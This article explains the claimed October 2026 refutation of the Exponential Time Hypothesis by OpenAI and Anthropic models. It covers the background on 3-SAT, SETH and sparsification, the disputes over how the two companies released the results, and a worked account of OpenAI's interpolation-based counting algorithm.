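# The October 2026 Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and Anthropic Models

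## Satisfiability, exponential time and the hypothesis

In October 2026 an AI model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about how long a computer needs to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. OpenAI announced its proof on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) came out soon after. Each proof is an algorithm that runs faster on large enough inputs than the hypothesis allowed.

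### The problem

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that are each either true or false. Each condition, or clause, is an OR of at most three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. Take the formula

$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z)$.

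Its three variables have eight possible assignments. The clause $(x \lor y \lor z)$ fails only when all three variables are false, $(\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z)$ fails only when $x$ and $z$ are true and $y$ is false, and $(\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z)$ fails only when $x$ and $y$ are true and $z$ is false. The other five assignments satisfy the formula. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a formula has any satisfying assignment, and #SAT is the problem of counting them. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because knowing the count settles whether a satisfying assignment exists. In k-SAT the clauses may have up to $k$ literals.

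This example is easy because no assignment violates two clauses at once. A clause on three different variables rules out one eighth of all assignments, and in general these eighths overlap in ways that depend on which variables the clauses share. It is hard to tell whether together they cover every assignment.

The obvious method is exhaustive search. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments, and checking each one takes time proportional to the length $L$ of the formula, so the search takes $O(2^n L)$ time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) starts from this bound. 2-SAT can be solved much faster, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

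A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give P = NP. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Work by Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin in the early 1970s showed that every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT in polynomial time, which makes 3-SAT NP-complete. The translation writes the checking procedure as a circuit of logic gates and gives the output of each gate its own variable. For an OR gate with inputs $x$ and $y$ and output $z$, the clauses $(\lnot x \lor z)$, $(\lnot y \lor z)$ and $(x \lor y \lor \lnot z)$ force $z$ to equal $x \lor y$. One more clause requires the output of the whole circuit to be true, so a satisfying assignment encodes a solution that passes the check. The translation adds variables, often many, which matters when running time is measured in terms of $n$ rather than only classified as polynomial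 or not.

### Exponential and subexponential time

An algorithm that takes $1.3^n$ steps is much faster than exhaustive search but still exponential. Since $1.3^n$ is about $2^{0.379n}$, the exponent $0.379n$ is a fixed fraction of $n$. A subexponential bound, written $2^{o(n)}$, has an exponent that eventually drops below every fixed fraction of $n$. The table uses $n/\log_2 n$ as an example of such an exponent.

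| Variables | $2^n$ steps | $1.3^n$ steps | $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{4}$ |
| 200 | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{22}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 1,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{113}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ |

At a billion steps a second, exhaustive search on 100 variables takes about 40 trillion years, and a $1.3^n$ algorithm takes about four minutes. With 200 variables, the $1.3^n$ algorithm takes about two million years. Each added variable doubles the $2^n$ running time of exhaustive search, and the $1.3^n$ running time doubles with every two to three added variables, regardless of the formula's size. For a $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ algorithm, the number of added variables needed to double the running time grows without limit as $n$ increases, from about 12 when $n$ is a thousand to about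 22 when $n$ is a million.

The sample exponent makes the 2026 algorithms look faster than they are. Their exponent is of the order of $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Even with the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, it stays below $n$ only once $n$ exceeds 65,536.

### The two hypotheses

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. In Brunner and colleagues' formulation, the hypothesis is that there is a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on $n$ variables in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. Under ETH, better algorithms might still lower the base of the exponential from 1.3 to 1.2 or 1.01, but the base could not fall below some constant greater than 1.

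Many papers use a slightly different version, which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) calls uniform ETH to distinguish it from the original. It states that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ time, up to a factor polynomial in the input length. The original implies the uniform version. The converse is unclear, because there might be a separate $2^{cn}$ algorithm for each fixed $c > 0$ but no way to combine them into one. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a single $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm, which refutes both versions.

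Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, states the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Under SETH, each clause length may allow some saving over exhaustive search, but the saving shrinks towards nothing as clauses get longer. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics present P ≠ NP, ETH and SETH as increasingly strong assumptions.

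The proof that SETH is stronger than ETH needs the sparsification lemma, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proved with Francis Zane. ETH is about clauses of length three, and SETH is about what happens as the length grows. The lemma rules out the possibility that 3-SAT takes subexponential time while $k$-SAT for large $k$ takes close to $2^n$.

### The sparsification lemma

A formula can have far more clauses than variables. On 100 variables there are 1,293,600 different clauses of three literals, and for $n$ variables the number grows as $n^3$. This is a problem because translations from 3-SAT to other problems usually build a gadget for every clause, so the size of their output depends on the number of clauses $m$ as well as on $n$.

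By the sparsification lemma, for every $k$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $C$ such that any k-SAT formula on $n$ variables is equivalent to an OR of at most $2^{\varepsilon n}$ k-SAT formulas on the same variables, each with at most $Cn$ clauses. An algorithm can write out all of these formulas in roughly $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time.

The encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis* sketches the proof, which looks for large sets of clauses that share a common part. If a thousand clauses all contain the literal $a$, then either $a$ is true, which satisfies all thousand, or $a$ is false, and each of them loses a literal. For a common part $A$ of any size, the step produces two new formulas. One replaces the whole set with the single clause $A$, and the other keeps the set but deletes $A$ from every clause in it. An assignment satisfies the old formula exactly when it satisfies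 at least one of the new ones. Since every step removes or shortens many clauses, the process cannot branch very often, and the number of formulas at the end stays below $2^{\varepsilon n}$. The process stops when no large overlapping sets remain. Each variable then appears in only a constant number of clauses, so the number of clauses is linear in $n$.

ETH is therefore equivalent whether one measures hardness in variables or in clauses. Suppose ETH holds, so that for some $c$ no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{cn}$ time, but some algorithm solves it in $2^{o(m)}$ time. Sparsifying with $\varepsilon = c/2$ gives at most $2^{cn/2}$ formulas, each with at most $Cn$ clauses. The algorithm handles each formula in $2^{o(n)}$ time, so the total is $2^{cn/2 + o(n)}$, which is below $2^{cn}$ and contradicts ETH. The other direction is immediate, since $m$ clauses contain at most $3m$ variables. Sparsification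 multiplies the running time by a factor of up to $2^{\varepsilon n}$. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) points out that this factor is harmless for ETH but too large for finer hypotheses, which therefore have to count variables and clauses together.

The lemma made it possible to derive lower bounds for other problems from ETH. Vertex Cover, for example, asks for a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. The standard translation turns a 3-SAT formula into a graph whose number of vertices is proportional to $n + m$, which after sparsification is proportional to $n$. An algorithm for Vertex Cover that was subexponential in the number of vertices would therefore give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The result that Vertex Cover has no such algorithm if ETH is true is called a conditional lower bound. Where the translation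 squares the size, as it does for many problems on planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges), the same reasoning rules out only $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ time.

The proof that SETH implies ETH also uses the lemma. Suppose ETH is false, so that 3-SAT has a $2^{\delta n}$ algorithm for every $\delta > 0$. Fix any $k$ and any small $\eta > 0$, and sparsify a k-SAT formula into $2^{\eta n}$ formulas of at most $Cn$ clauses each. Then split the long clauses into short ones by adding new variables. For example, $(a \lor b \lor c \lor d)$ becomes $(a \lor b \lor u) \land (\lnot u \lor c \lor d)$, and a clause of length $k$ needs $k-3$ new variables. The result is a 3-SAT formula on at most $(1 + kC)n$ variables. Running the 3-SAT algorithm with $\delta = \eta/(1+kC)$ takes $2^{\eta n}$ time on each formula and $2^{2\eta n}$ on all of them. Since $\eta$ was arbitrary, k-SAT is subexponential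 for every fixed $k$, which contradicts SETH. The argument needs sparsification because a formula with $n^k$ clauses would require so many new variables that the saving would vanish.

The two companies' algorithms do not need this detour. As *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) stresses, they solve the harder counting problem directly, in $2^{o(n)}$ time for every fixed $k$.

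### Faster algorithms before 2026

For four decades researchers improved on $2^n$ by lowering the base. The oldest approach is branching. Any assignment that satisfies a clause $(a \lor b \lor c)$ makes $a$ true, or makes $a$ false and $b$ true, or makes both false and $c$ true. An algorithm can try each case and simplify the formula. In the University of Maryland's teaching slides *Good but still Exp Algorithms for 3SAT*, the algorithm removes any clause with a true literal and abandons a branch when all the literals in a clause are false. The three cases fix one, two and three variables, so the running time obeys $T(n) = T(n-1) + T(n-2) + T(n-3)$, which grows as $1.84^n$.

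Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer found a faster algorithm in 1985. If a choice satisfies every clause containing a variable it sets, their algorithm keeps that choice and skips the alternatives. Otherwise, some clause is left with at most two literals, and the algorithm can branch on that clause next, with only two cases to try. The recurrence becomes $T(n) = T(n-1) + T(n-2)$, the same as for the Fibonacci numbers, and the base of the exponential falls to the golden ratio, about 1.618. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, uses this algorithm to show how an algorithm can beat exhaustive search and still take exponential time.

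Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm is a random walk that starts from a random assignment. As long as some clause is false, the algorithm picks one, chooses one of its three variables at random and flips it. After $3n$ flips without success, it starts again from a new random assignment. Any given satisfying assignment must disagree with the current one on at least one variable of the false clause, so each flip moves closer to it with probability at least 1/3 and away from it with probability at most 2/3. A walk with those odds that starts $j$ flips away reaches the satisfying assignment with probability about $(1/2)^j$. Each variable in the random start is equally likely to be right, contributing a factor of 1, or wrong, contributing a factor of 1/2, so the average factor is 3/4 per variable. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability about $(3/4)^n$, and about $(4/3)^n$ attempts suffice,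 which gives a base of 1.334. Robin Moser and Dominik Scheder removed the randomness in 2011 with almost no loss of speed.

The algorithm that eventually held the record, PPSZ, was published in 1998 by Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Zane. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses already forces the next variable's value, it sets that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. When a 3-SAT formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, the algorithm has to guess only about 38.6% of the variables on average, which gives a running time of about $2^{0.386n}$, or a base just under 1.308. For formulas with many satisfying assignments, the 1998 analysis gave only a base of about 1.36, but Timon Hertli proved in 2011 that 1.308 holds for them too. Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Haim Kaplan, Or Zamir and Uri Zwick reached 1.307 in 2019 for formulas with one solution by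 biasing the coin, and in 2021 Scheder proved a bound of 1.306973 for PPSZ itself on the same formulas.

### Why researchers believed the hypothesis

ETH was unproven, and nobody expected a proof soon, because it would also have proved P ≠ NP. Researchers' evidence for it was mainly this record of algorithms. MIT's *SAT Algorithms* (2020), a set of course notes, introduces ETH and SETH just before the best known methods. A later version explains that to understand why people believe the conjectures, one has to know the techniques for solving SAT faster. Those techniques differ a good deal, but none of them brought the base of the exponential running time close to 1. The notes add that solvers often handle SAT very efficiently in practice. This was never evidence against ETH, because ETH is about the worst case.

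The pattern was even more suggestive for SETH. Schöning's analysis, applied to clauses of length $k$, gives a base of $2(1 - 1/k)$, which is 1.5 for 4-SAT and 1.8 for 10-SAT, and approaches 2 as $k$ grows. PPSZ has smaller bases, but they also approach 2.

Researchers also believed ETH because it fitted so well with what algorithm designers were finding. Many planar graph problems have algorithms that run in $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ time, and ETH implied that nothing much faster was possible. The simplest way to find $k$ mutually connected vertices in a graph of $n$ vertices takes $n^{O(k)}$ time, and ETH implied that this was also essentially optimal. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had also used SERF reductions, which carry subexponential algorithms from one problem to another, to show that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists if and only if one exists for each of a family of other problems,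 including graph colouring and Vertex Cover. People had worked on these problems for decades without finding a subexponential algorithm for any of them.

The hypothesis became a routine assumption. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that rely on it, and Brunner and colleagues refer to "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds.

Ryan Williams, who works on these questions, said in the slides for his talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believed SETH was false and that this was the minority opinion. He joked that he ran no risk of anyone proving him wrong in his lifetime. In 2016, ten years before the refutation, Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, on the Computational Complexity blog, that one could not be completely confident of SETH and other strong assumptions, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them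 in the near future.

Decades of diminishing returns from satisfiability algorithms were weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seemed at the time. Branching, the random walk and PPSZ all search for one satisfying assignment, whereas the algorithms that refuted the hypothesis count all of them, so slowing progress on search showed little about what counting could achieve.

### What the refutation leaves open

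3-SAT still has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and whether P equals NP remains an open question. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so its refutation removes one possible way to prove P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could still be true. On a formula with a million variables, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs about $2^{60}$ steps, while the new bound, again with its hidden constant set to 1, allows about $2^{967{,}000}$.

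The result also does not speed up every problem in NP, even though every such problem translates into 3-SAT. Computational Complexity gives the example of the Traveling Salesman problem, whose translation adds so many variables that the small saving on 3-SAT disappears and the best algorithm still takes roughly $2^n$ time. Bringing all of NP down to subexponential time by this route would require solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ time, with an exponent smaller than any fixed positive power of $n$, but the exponent in the new algorithms is only slightly smaller than $n$.

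## How the two models found the results and how they were published

Both models found their algorithms on Friday, October 16, 2026, and the companies announced them on Monday, October 26. Anthropic gives the date of discovery in the provenance statement for its paper, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the same date for OpenAI's model. OpenAI had a formalization in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on October 17, and its manuscript is dated October 25. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the manuscript, probably because it came first.

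OpenAI announced its result before Anthropic released its paper, according to Computational Complexity. The online archive Hexagon timestamped Anthropic's paper at 05:12 UTC on October 27 (10:12 p.m. on October 26 in California). Anthropic mentions OpenAI's result in the provenance statement, so when it finished that statement, it knew that OpenAI claimed a similar proof.

The two results share a date, both algorithms count satisfying assignments, and the papers state the same time bound. Anthropic describes the discoveries as independent and concurrent, as does Самойлова (2026) in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, written for the Russian science magazine N + 1. The close timing is less surprising because OpenAI had recently given a model thousands of open problems, and any company that tried a new model on complexity theory would probably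 include ETH. If both companies had strong enough models by mid-October, their proofs would arrive close together, though the exact match of dates would still be luck.

### What the companies disclosed about the work

Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude, its family of language models, with finding the core algorithm. The model generated 14 million output tokens and had no human input, which presumably means none after someone had set the problem. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so 14 million tokens is roughly ten million words of English, or about a hundred novels. The count excludes the later work, in which Anthropic's researchers and Claude improved the presentation and AI models wrote the Lean proof.

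OpenAI also used an internal model. According to Novaknown's summary of reporting in the journal Science, the model's first version of the proof was "completely unreadable" and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The announcement came ten days after the discovery, so the rewriting probably determined when OpenAI could publish.

The human work that the two companies have described therefore began after an algorithm existed. In mathematics, the people who write up a proof have usually thought of it themselves and already know why it works, but OpenAI's team had to work out the idea from a text that was very hard to follow.

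### The earlier releases

OpenAI says its release process is still evolving in response to feedback from academic communities. It had received a lot of feedback by late October.

Some of its earlier results reached specialists through private messages shortly before publication. Yuen describes an example from quantum complexity theory in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he had proved a polynomial bound on how fast a certain quantity decays when a quantum game is repeated in parallel, and the exponential version remained one of his favourite open problems. Lijie Chen sent him and a couple of others a write-up of a proof. Yuen was busy and had not looked at it when the result became public a couple of days later. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because it supposedly had a Lean formalization, but expected to need some time to digest it.

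A much more public dispute followed in September. On September 8 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe the motion of fluids, and the model proved that in three dimensions a solution can develop a singularity in finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that the effort took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents. OpenAI executives told reporters that it cost "millions of dollars". The search for the 3-SAT algorithm was probably far smaller, since Anthropic's 14 million tokens, spread over 10,000 agents, would come to 1,400 tokens each, or about two pages of text.

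The argument was about how OpenAI came to work on the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* dates the start of the effort to September 1, after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions about fluids. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

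OpenAI replied that it had not accessed the two researchers' specific user data while working on the proof. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different now that OpenAI could see the other work. He acknowledged that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted the effort. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI also said that the theorems differed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had resolved a version of a problem about the related Euler equations with no external force on the fluid, whereas OpenAI's fluid has a smooth force applied throughout. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

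None of these replies could settle the matter for other researchers, because only the company could check the facts in dispute. Checking a published proof does not show a mathematician which rumours or training data led to it.

The next release caused trouble because of its size. On Tuesday, October 6, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once, which would take almost fourteen years to read at one paper a week. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, compared the release's effect on mathematicians to the anxiety that software engineers had felt for months. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the papers fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group covers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

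### Shepherds and three release strategies

On October 26, OpenAI announced three results instead of hundreds. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still had to be turned into scientific understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", its word for people who organize a group to understand a new result.

A mathematical paper normally gives readers reason to believe a theorem and explains why it is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. The phrase "raw research data" separates these two functions. A Lean proof can give reason to believe a theorem almost without readers. The shepherds' groups were meant to supply the explanation, although the physics group soon found that it also had to examine the claim itself.

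The shepherds advised a different strategy in each field. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, sets out all three.

In mathematics, the model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI published the AI-written argument outright and left researchers to organize their own efforts to interpret it.

In computer science, OpenAI published its material and also arranged for an outside group to study it. Anyone could download the manuscript and the Lean proof of the ETH refutation from GitHub without waiting for the group. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound.

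OpenAI kept its physics material private and let a panel of experts decide how to release it. The result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the accepted account of the strong nuclear force. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on that force, chairs the panel. Its other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

The panel held the proof materials back for most of a month and then gave up the policy. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain both decisions in their fourth statement, published on November 25 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. OpenAI had approached them with an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for. They thought they were responsible for checking such a claim before distributing it, and they wanted a rule they could apply to anyone.

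The check found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The panel formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The panel also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Douglas and colleagues take this as an argument for a short, fixed delay, so that a group can publish a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that the people who apply such a rule should not also set it. Until physicists have discussed the question openly, preferably through a professional society, the panel will not delay releases. On November 25 it published everything it still held, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of.

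The panel caught a mismatch that Lean could not have caught, which is an argument for having shepherds. It is a weaker argument for secrecy, because outside readers could have looked for the same mismatch in a public file, and the panel could have published its findings whenever they were ready.

The new process addressed the complaint about the number of papers in October more directly than the complaint about September. Three results are few enough for a field to study. The physicists also made fair attribution part of their review, which can help earlier authors whose published work a proof uses. But the review would not show how a company chose its problem or whether its model had learned from a researcher's private drafts.

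### The examination by Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT for the ETH result, and he brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Williams had long believed its stronger form to be false. All three know the failed attempts at faster satisfiability algorithms as well as anyone.

They explained their role to colleagues in an open letter, *Message to the TCS (theoretical computer science) Community on ETH*. They wrote that OpenAI had told them it had a claimed refutation and planned to release the supporting documents. Their names might appear in connection with that release, so they wanted to give their own perspective, and they invited the community to take part.

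The three examiners took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement, according to Science. OpenAI chose whom to approach, but these terms leave the examiners free to publish any error they find, with no fee to lose if they do. In the October 26 post that opened their discussion blog, they wrote, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

The public examination happens mainly on the blog. Since October 30 it has had a replication page where volunteers report checks of both companies' Lean proofs. Totó Busnello read both formal statements by hand, and Carlos Toledo reported additional machine checks of both proofs on November 6.

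Novaknown found that by November 28 the three examiners had not published a report or set a date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking the community what form it should take. A conference might follow, possibly in person in 2027.

We can infer little about the proof from a month without a report. In 2015 László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. No one found a serious error in the running-time analysis until Harald Helfgott did about fourteen months later, and Babai repaired it within days. Babai's readers had only a written argument, but the ETH examiners also have two Lean proofs, so much of their work is to find out what the new ideas are and where else they apply.

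### Anthropic's release

Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers. Like OpenAI, it put its paper and Lean files on GitHub, and it also posted the paper to Hexagon, a research archive still in beta. The entry lists Anthropic as the author, with no individual names. Readers can download the paper and its source files, and the licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the text as long as they credit it.

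Hexagon's entries also include information that conventional preprints usually lack. Anthropic's paper has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The provenance statement, which gives the date of the discovery and the number of tokens, has its own section alongside the abstract and the references.

Proofs don't usually carry a label about human understanding, because readers assume that authors understand what they have written. Here the label means that the people who released the paper may be unable to answer questions about some of its steps. It does not lower the standard of proof, since Lean's check does not depend on whether anyone understands the argument. OpenAI had the same gap in understanding in mind when it called its own manuscripts raw data.

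Anthropic's approach was close to what AGMAI, an outside expert advisory group on mathematics and AI, had just recommended. On October 25, IT之家 reported, the group advised companies to post results to a preprint archive rather than give selected people early access. It also asked them to include formal proofs, explain how they had chosen the problem, and help pay for interpreting the results. Anthropic released its paper and formal proof to everyone at the same time. However, the organized effort to interpret the refutation came from the three theorists OpenAI had brought together, whose blog discussion also helps explain Anthropic's proof.

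## OpenAI's algorithm, step by step

OpenAI's main theorem is about counting. For every fixed $k$, a deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of any k-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The hidden constants depend on $k$ but not on the formula. The algorithm uses polynomial memory. If $m$ is at most a constant times $n$, the $\log\log n$ factor disappears.

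The manuscript's main text develops an interpolation algorithm with a slightly worse exponent than the theorem's, and Appendix D gives a recursive algorithm that attains the theorem's bound. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the interpolation algorithm in plain terms and traces the parameters of the recursive one. For readers who want a full proof, Computational Complexity recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's exposition.

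### Why the bound refutes both hypotheses

Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $C\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, where $C$ is the hidden constant. If logarithms are to base 2 and $n = 2^{2^j}$, then $\log n = 2^j$ and $\log\log n = j$. The quotient is then $Cj/2^{j/2}$, which is about $0.31C$ for $j=10$, $0.02C$ for $j=20$ and $0.00004C$ for $j=40$. It tends to zero for any $C$, so the exponent is $o(n)$. For fixed $k$ there are at most $(2n+1)^k$ different clauses, so the factor $(n+m)^{O(1)}$ is polynomial in $n$ and adds only $O(\log n)$ to the exponent, which is also $o(n)$.

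The theorem contradicts ETH when $k=3$. For every $c > 0$, the exponent is below $cn$ once $n is large enough, and smaller $n$ add only a constant. The theorem also contradicts SETH directly because it covers every fixed clause length $k$, although the size at which the saving begins may grow with $k$.

### From clauses to one large sum

The interpolation algorithm turns each clause into a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For $x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial is

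$$\varphi = 1-(1-x_1)\,x_2\,(1-x_3).$$

The product of all the clause polynomials is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. Adding it up over all $2^n$ assignments therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments:

$$\#F = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n}\ \prod_e \varphi_e(x).$$

This is still exhaustive search in another notation. It would be much faster if the formula split into independent parts. Suppose that 100 variables form two groups of 50 and that no clause uses variables from both groups. The sum is then a product of two smaller sums, and computing both takes $2 \times 2^{50}$ steps instead of $2^{100}$.

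Hard formulas do not split up this way. If you divide the variables of a random formula with enough clauses into two large groups, a large share of the clauses will contain variables from both. Mathematicians call such well-connected structures expanders, and the standard counting methods that break a formula into pieces fail on them.

### Cutting links with a parameter

OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by embedding the formula in a family of sums that depend on a parameter $T$. At $T=0$ the sum is the original one. At certain other values of $T$, the sum nearly splits into separate pieces, so the algorithm can compute it quickly. Because the sum is a polynomial in $T$, the algorithm can then use these results to recover the value at $T=0$.

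Dias and Lima illustrate this with the formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$, which has five satisfying assignments. The two clauses share $x_2$. The first clause stays the same, but in the second, the blend $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$ replaces $x_2$. The blend equals $x_2$ at $T=0$ and $x_3$ at $T=1$.

The new sum is easy to work out by hand. When $x_3 = 1$, the second clause polynomial equals 1 for every $T$, and three choices of $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfy the first clause. When $x_3 = 0$, the second clause polynomial equals $(1-T)x_2$. Two choices have $x_2=1$, and both satisfy the first clause, so they contribute $2(1-T)$. The total is

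$$H(T) = 3 + 2(1-T) = 5 - 2T.$$

An algorithm that cannot compute the full sum in the time available would evaluate $H$ at $T=1$. There the second clause is $x_3 \lor x_3$, which does not involve $x_2$. The sum is then the product of a sum over $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is 3, and a sum over $x_3$, which is 1, so $H(1) = 3$.

One value does not determine a line, so the algorithm also needs the slope at $T=1$. The blend changes at the rate $x_3 - x_2$, which involves both groups again. But the derivative of the second clause polynomial is $(x_3-x_2)(1-x_3)$, and for values 0 and 1 this is just $-x_2(1-x_3)$. The slope is therefore also a product of two separate sums:

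$$H'(1) = -\Big(\sum_{x_1,x_2}\varphi_1\, x_2\Big)\Big(\sum_{x_3}(1-x_3)\Big) = -2\cdot 1.$$

Going back from $T=1$ to $T=0$ gives $H(0) = 3+2 = 5$, the correct count. At other values of $T$ the sum may not be a whole number and doesn't count anything, but this doesn't matter as long as the sum lies on the same polynomial.

### Balancing three costs

In a large formula the polynomial has a high degree, and the algorithm needs many values and derivatives. OpenAI keeps the degree down by making every variable occur at most three times. If a variable occurs $s$ times, the algorithm replaces it with copies $x_1,\dots,x_s$, one for each occurrence, and adds the clauses $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2),\dots,(\lnot x_s \lor x_1)$. These clauses make each copy imply the next around the cycle, so all copies must agree and the number of satisfying assignments stays the same.

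Each occurrence of a variable in a clause then gets its own blend, whose weights are polynomials in $T$ of degree at most $R$. There are at most $3n$ occurrences, so $H$ has degree at most $3nR$. The algorithm chooses a set $X$ of values of $T$ and computes $H$ and its first $q \approx 3nR/|X|$ derivatives at each one. Hermite interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial from its values and derivatives, then gives $H(0)$.

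At each point in $X$, the construction divides the variables into $r$ groups of at most $2n/r$ variables. It cannot cut every link between the groups. Instead it allows clauses to depend on other groups through a few weighted sums, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm runs through every combination of values that these sums can take, and for each combination the groups are independent. If there are at most $2\varepsilon n$ such sums and each takes at most $2D+1$ values, the cost at one point is, up to polynomial factors,

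$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\le q} 2^j\binom{n}{j}}_{\text{derivatives}} \times \underbrace{(2D+1)^{2\varepsilon n}}_{\text{values of the sums}} \times \underbrace{2^{2n/r}}_{\text{counting in one group}}.$$

Taking logarithms gives an exponent of order

$$n\left(\frac{R}{|X|}\log\frac{|X|}{R} + \varepsilon\log D + \frac1r\right).$$

The three costs pull against each other. Smaller groups have more links between them and need more weighted sums, while fewer sums or fewer points mean more derivatives. Dias and Lima describe the construction that controls all three at once as the technical heart of the proof. It has $R \approx \sqrt{\log n}$ and $|X| \approx \log n/\log\log n$, so $R/|X|$ is about $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, and the logarithm next to it contributes another factor of $\log\log n$. It also has $r \approx \sqrt{\log n}/(\log\log n)^2$ groups and $\varepsilon \approx 1/(r\log n)$. Since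 $D$ is at most a small power of $n$, $\varepsilon\log D$ is of order $1/r$. All three terms are then of order $(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$, and the running time is

$$2^{O(n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is already subexponential, which would be enough to refute ETH. It applies directly when $m$ is at most a constant times $n$, because making copies then leaves $O(n)$ variables.

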